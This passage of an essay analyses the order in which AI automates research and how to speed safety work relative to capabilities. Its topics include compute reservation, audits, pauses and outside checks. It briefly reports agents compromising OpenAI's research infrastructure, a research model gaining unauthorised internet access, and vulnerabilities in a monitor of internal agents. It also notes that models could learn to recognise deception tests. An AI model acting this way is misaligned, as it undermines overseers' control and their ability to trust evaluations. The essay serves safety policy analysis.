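A different order would also create new dangers. It can take years to find out who was right about a legal dispute or a course of treatment, so developers might train models on what senior professionals approved of. The models would then learn to write convincing documents, not necessarily correct ones. Governments could also come to depend on AI for routine administration before anyone knew how to check its alignment, and officials would then rely on briefings drafted by the systems they regulate.

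### Everything at about the same pace

If all kinds of work advanced together, no field would fall behind, but AI research could speed up more than under any other order. Coding agents alone can at most double the speed of a researcher who spends half the time coding, while AI that made every part of the job three times faster would triple it. AI's uneven skills currently slow research, and the people who do the remaining work have a chance to notice when something has gone wrong.

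In this history, safety research would speed up along with capabilities research. Most industries would pay for AI, and most workers would see it change their jobs at around the same time, so governments would be under pressure to respond but would have less time to do it. Whether this is better than the real order depends on whether the danger comes mainly from one field advancing faster than another or from the overall speed. If governments need five years to set up an inspection system, it doesn't help them much if alignment research also goes three times as fast.

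AI may be starting to automate tasks more evenly, at least within software. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to an Anthropic figure reported by Tom's Hardware. Those are still coding tasks, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed for them later that year. But if unclear instructions stop being an obstacle in programming, they may soon stop being one elsewhere.

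### Could the order have been otherwise?

Software may well come first in any plausible history, because AI is itself software. A company that wanted only to automate medicine would still need programmers to build its medical AI, and it would want to give those programmers coding agents as soon as it could make them. Programming would also still suit reinforcement learning, since tests can score the work.

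Better coding also helps to produce the next model in a way that better legal drafting doesn't. Anthropic regularly tests how much new models can speed up AI training code. According to Tom's Hardware, the speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and MiniMax work under different commercial conditions, but they have also built large collections of coding tasks with tests. This is some evidence that developers focus on software for technical reasons, though they all read the same papers and compete on the same benchmarks, which could also explain the similarity.

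Other examples show that the order of automation depends heavily on what people choose to build. In 2020, when no language model could yet do a programmer's ordinary work, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Biologists had made AlphaFold possible by depositing the shapes they measured in a public database for decades, and by running a regular contest since 1994 in which teams predicted unpublished shapes. Alphabet funded self-driving cars for well over a decade before its taxis ran without drivers on a large scale.

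Software's advantages also came from programmers' choices to write automatic tests and publish an enormous amount of code for free. If companies had kept nearly all code secret and most programmers had checked their work by hand, AI developers would have had far less code to train on and few ready-made tests for checking a model's output. AI might then have automated programming not much earlier than accounting.

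Software probably comes early in almost any scenario where AI advances through language models, because those models handle text and computers can run code. It is less certain how far ahead software gets and how soon safety research follows. AlphaFold and software both moved early partly because people had already built good data and a good test, and safety researchers can try to build both for at least some of their problems. Wehner says his forecast becomes much less relevant if AI advances by some route other than today's language models.

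### Differential technological development

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. This can help without preventing any technology forever, because the order in which two inventions arrive can matter a great deal, as with a new weapon and the defence against it.

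In AI research, changing the order means automating safety research sooner or capabilities research later. Wehner finds the first more practical because people outside the companies can do much of it without permission. The usual objection is that work intended for safety also improves capabilities. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Researchers concerned with safety did much of the early work on it, and it later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract a mass market.

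A measure with some spillover can still be worthwhile. Suppose a new tool would make the speed-up in alignment research arrive 12 months earlier and the speed-up in capabilities research arrive three months earlier. In Wehner's first future, the gap between the two speed-ups would shrink from 24 months to 15, but the rapid progress would start three months sooner. Someone who worries mainly about the gap should welcome the tool, but someone who thinks governments need every available month might not.

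### Making safety research easier to automate

In Wehner's model, safety is furthest behind in the quality of its feedback, so he recommends turning more safety problems into tasks that can be scored. Researchers could train models to have a known fault and test whether a method finds it. They could also build simulated companies in which one team of agents attempts sabotage and another tries to catch it. There is direct evidence that this approach can work, since Anthropic's agents were able to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models largely because benchmarks for those behaviours already existed.

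Companies can also train on these measures to make a better product. Customers want an agent that reports its failures honestly, and a company that can offer one will sell more and have more money for capabilities research. A benchmark for automated safety researchers also rewards planning and running experiments, which capabilities researchers need too. This spillover is acceptable if the measure captures a real danger, but not if the measure is poor, because developers then get the commercial benefit along with false reassurance.

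Better records of safety research would help agents learn how the work is done. Wehner suggests that researchers release internal notes and failed experiments, and even record their brainstorming sessions, and that funders reward them for it. A more mundane step is to improve the documentation of safety-related software packages. When researchers tried to give the coding tool Cursor access to this documentation, they found it was either missing or in a form the tool couldn't use well. Fixing that would take little effort and have little spillover.

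Records of how experts choose between ideas are riskier. Public data has few examples of good research judgement, so a model could also learn from these records how to choose capabilities experiments. Published accounts of how evaluators catch deceptive models may also end up in training data and teach future models to recognise the tests. Wehner gives the amount of data the lowest weight of his seven factors, so under his weighting better records would change the order only slightly.

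The only drawback of giving safety researchers new models first would be delay. In Wehner's example, a company uses each new model only for safety research for one month. Suppose a new model arrives every four months and makes researchers 1.3 times as productive as the last one did. Between one model and the next, safety researchers would do 5.2 months' worth of work at the old rate, and capabilities researchers would do 4.9, so safety would gain a modest advantage of about 6%. A three-month head start would raise that to 21%, but a company in a close race is much less likely to accept it.

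During the head start, safety staff would also learn what the model is good at, write instructions that work and fix the tools around it. Capabilities researchers could use all of this as soon as they got access. Companies would have to keep the two groups apart to prevent this, but those same companies have the most to gain from letting them talk.

### Reserving computing power

A company could promise a fixed share of its computing power to safety. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that was meant to build an automated alignment researcher within four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Leike, who had co-led the team, said that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

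Safety research's current share of computing power appears to be small. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. The estimate covers only computing power for AI R&D, not what the company uses to serve customers. One week may not be typical. Safety research also generally needs less computing power than capabilities research, so the 6% doesn't measure its share of research effort.

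A company could easily keep such a promise by relabeling its work. Training an agent not to cheat on its tests makes it both safer and more useful, and the company could count the whole training run as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that counts any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This prevents the relabeling, but it gives companies no credit for some of the most useful safety work.

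Under their proposal, a company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and, for research jobs, the code and data it used. AI and people would together sort the jobs into categories. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the result. For jobs that run a model for staff or customers, the log would also record which model was used, so an auditor could use it to check a promise of early access.

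Dean and Larsen admit that a determined company could defeat the basic version, for example by renting chips elsewhere or misclassifying its research. They think extra auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. In their invented example, a company uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research before an agreed slowdown and 20% afterwards. An error of six percentage points would be small enough to confirm that cut, but too large to check a small share of computing power reserved for safety, because all research without capabilities benefits takes only 4% in the same example.

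The example also shows that computing power taken away from capabilities research need not go to safety. A company would have a strong reason to use it to serve customers instead, because that brings in money. This would still slow the race for a while, although the revenue could later pay for more chips.

### Slowing capabilities research

Slowing capabilities research directly may not avoid the spillover problem, because the effort can move elsewhere. OpenAI has published unusually clear figures on this. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the system that runs its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

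On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack skills. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2% in the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which OpenAI calculates made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models used about a quarter of the total before this restriction, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

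The restriction moved a possibly dangerous model into more secure surroundings, as intended, but did much less to reduce the amount of training. A government that wanted to slow capabilities research would therefore have to limit a company's total research computing power, or at least monitor where the displaced work went. Displacement can also happen between companies. Anthropic says it would slow down or pause only if competitors at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would just change who leads (Tom's Hardware).

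OpenAI paused work again from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The pause shows that a leading company can halt its most valuable work for 11 days and then carry on. But pausing evaluation also stopped some of the research into how those models behave. And if computing power moved to other models, as it had in August, capabilities research as a whole may not have slowed much.

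### A check that Anthropic dropped

Someone outside the company needs to confirm any promise about computing power, and Anthropic came close to allowing this in 2026. METR's assessment was originally going to include a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. The published assessment therefore neither supports nor contradicts Anthropic's figure of 6%.

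Anthropic was able to drop the check while the work was under way, and the check concerned the best measure of whether a company gives safety research a fair share of its resources. Dropping it doesn't show that Anthropic had something to hide. METR calls its access "unprecedented" in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, and the data it saw included the computing power used for different kinds of training.

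Since September, Anthropic has been in the odd position of recommending much the same measurement to everyone. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate computing power. It says Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would be an improvement if the evaluators could finish any check they started.

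Outside inspections can find real problems. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. The findings apply to the system as it existed up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this.

### Will companies give automated labour to safety?

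Sceptics doubt that any of these measures will matter much, because they expect companies to use automated researchers as they use human ones. AI companies already employ many excellent researchers, and most of them work on capabilities. The sceptics ask why companies would assign most of their AI researchers to alignment when they haven't done so with their human ones. When the first company automates research, its nearest competitor may be only a few months behind, and the argument for staying ahead will be as persuasive as it is today.

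A company might answer that today's models are not dangerous enough to justify such a change, and that it will make the change when they are. The sceptics would find this easier to believe if companies accepted more of the drawbacks now. Semafor reports that Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction by dropping a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

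The best reply is that safety may not need a larger share of research effort. If a company keeps giving 5% of its effort to alignment, and AI makes all of its researchers more productive, alignment researchers will get much more done just as the problem becomes harder. They may even gain more than capabilities researchers, because their work depends less on computing power.

Suppose that AI multiplies labour 100-fold in both fields while the computing power for experiments stays the same. Capabilities research, with a weight of 0.5 on labour, would go 10 times as fast (100^0.5), and safety research, with a weight of 0.8, would go about 40 times as fast (100^0.8). But if the argument about fuzzy tasks is right, AI will be less useful in safety research. If it multiplied safety labour only 10-fold, safety research would go about 6 times as fast and would fall behind capabilities research. So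 a constant share could be ample or far too little, depending on how useful agents turn out to be at the parts of safety research that are hardest to check.

Companies can also reassign agents much faster than people. During OpenAI's restrictions between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments with Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. A large part of the company's most advanced work shifted towards safety within days. But this shift followed a serious incident and was partly a condition for resuming normal training, whereas the sceptics' prediction is about what companies do when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

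In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, who would be among the people carrying out such a shift, called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. An August report by the think tank IFP, which describes the letter, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them. If verification worked, a company could give more of its automated labour to safety without simply handing the lead to a competitor.
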